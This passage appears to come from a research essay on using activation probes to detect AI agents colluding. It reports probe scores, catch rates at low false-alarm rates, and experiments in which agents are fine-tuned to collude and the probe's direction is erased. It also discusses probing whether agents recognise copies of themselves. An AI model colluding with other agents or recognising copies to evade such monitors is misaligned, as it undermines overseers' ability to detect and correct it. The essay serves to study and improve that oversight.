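The perfect score in the second row came mostly from a difference in the prompts, since those of agents that refused included an extra sentence saying that they had declined. The probe trained on free choices couldn't rely on this difference, because all the agents in its data had the same prompt. Its score of 0.73 suggests that activations contain some information about the decision itself. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, its best version caught only 45% of attempts.

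Probes can also respond to a goal that no prompt mentions. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and gave every agent the same honest prompt. The probe trained with refusers achieved an AUROC of 0.995 in distinguishing these agents from ones fine-tuned on honest replies. It may have detected a shared goal, or only traces of how the colluders' replies were written.

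The direction that this probe uses seems to contribute to collusion. When the researchers erased it from colluders' activations, their success rate fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction made little difference. But adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude.

A positive result from such a probe is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may mean only that an agent was told to collude. A negative result is weak evidence of honesty, especially if nobody told the agents to collude. Neither result shows whether the agents recognised each other as copies. In the main experiments, colluders and honest agents ran on the same model, so any probe that distinguished them must have used something other than a shared model.

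Researchers could adapt the method to recognition by training a probe to distinguish agents facing a copy from agents facing a different model. The prompts would have to be identical and contain no information about the counterpart, or the probe might learn to detect that information, as the collusion probes did. The probe should also work with models and wordings absent from its training, since otherwise it might have learned only the style of one particular different model. Even a successful probe would show only that the activations contain information about the counterpart. To find out whether the agent uses that information, researchers would have to edit the activations and see whether its choices change.

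All of this requires access to activations, which developers have for their own models and anyone can get for open-weight ones. The manufacturer and the wholesaler rent a closed model, so they would have to rely on behavioural experiments and the model's answers to questions. Their provider already knows that the two agents are copies, but it could read their activations to investigate whether either has noticed.
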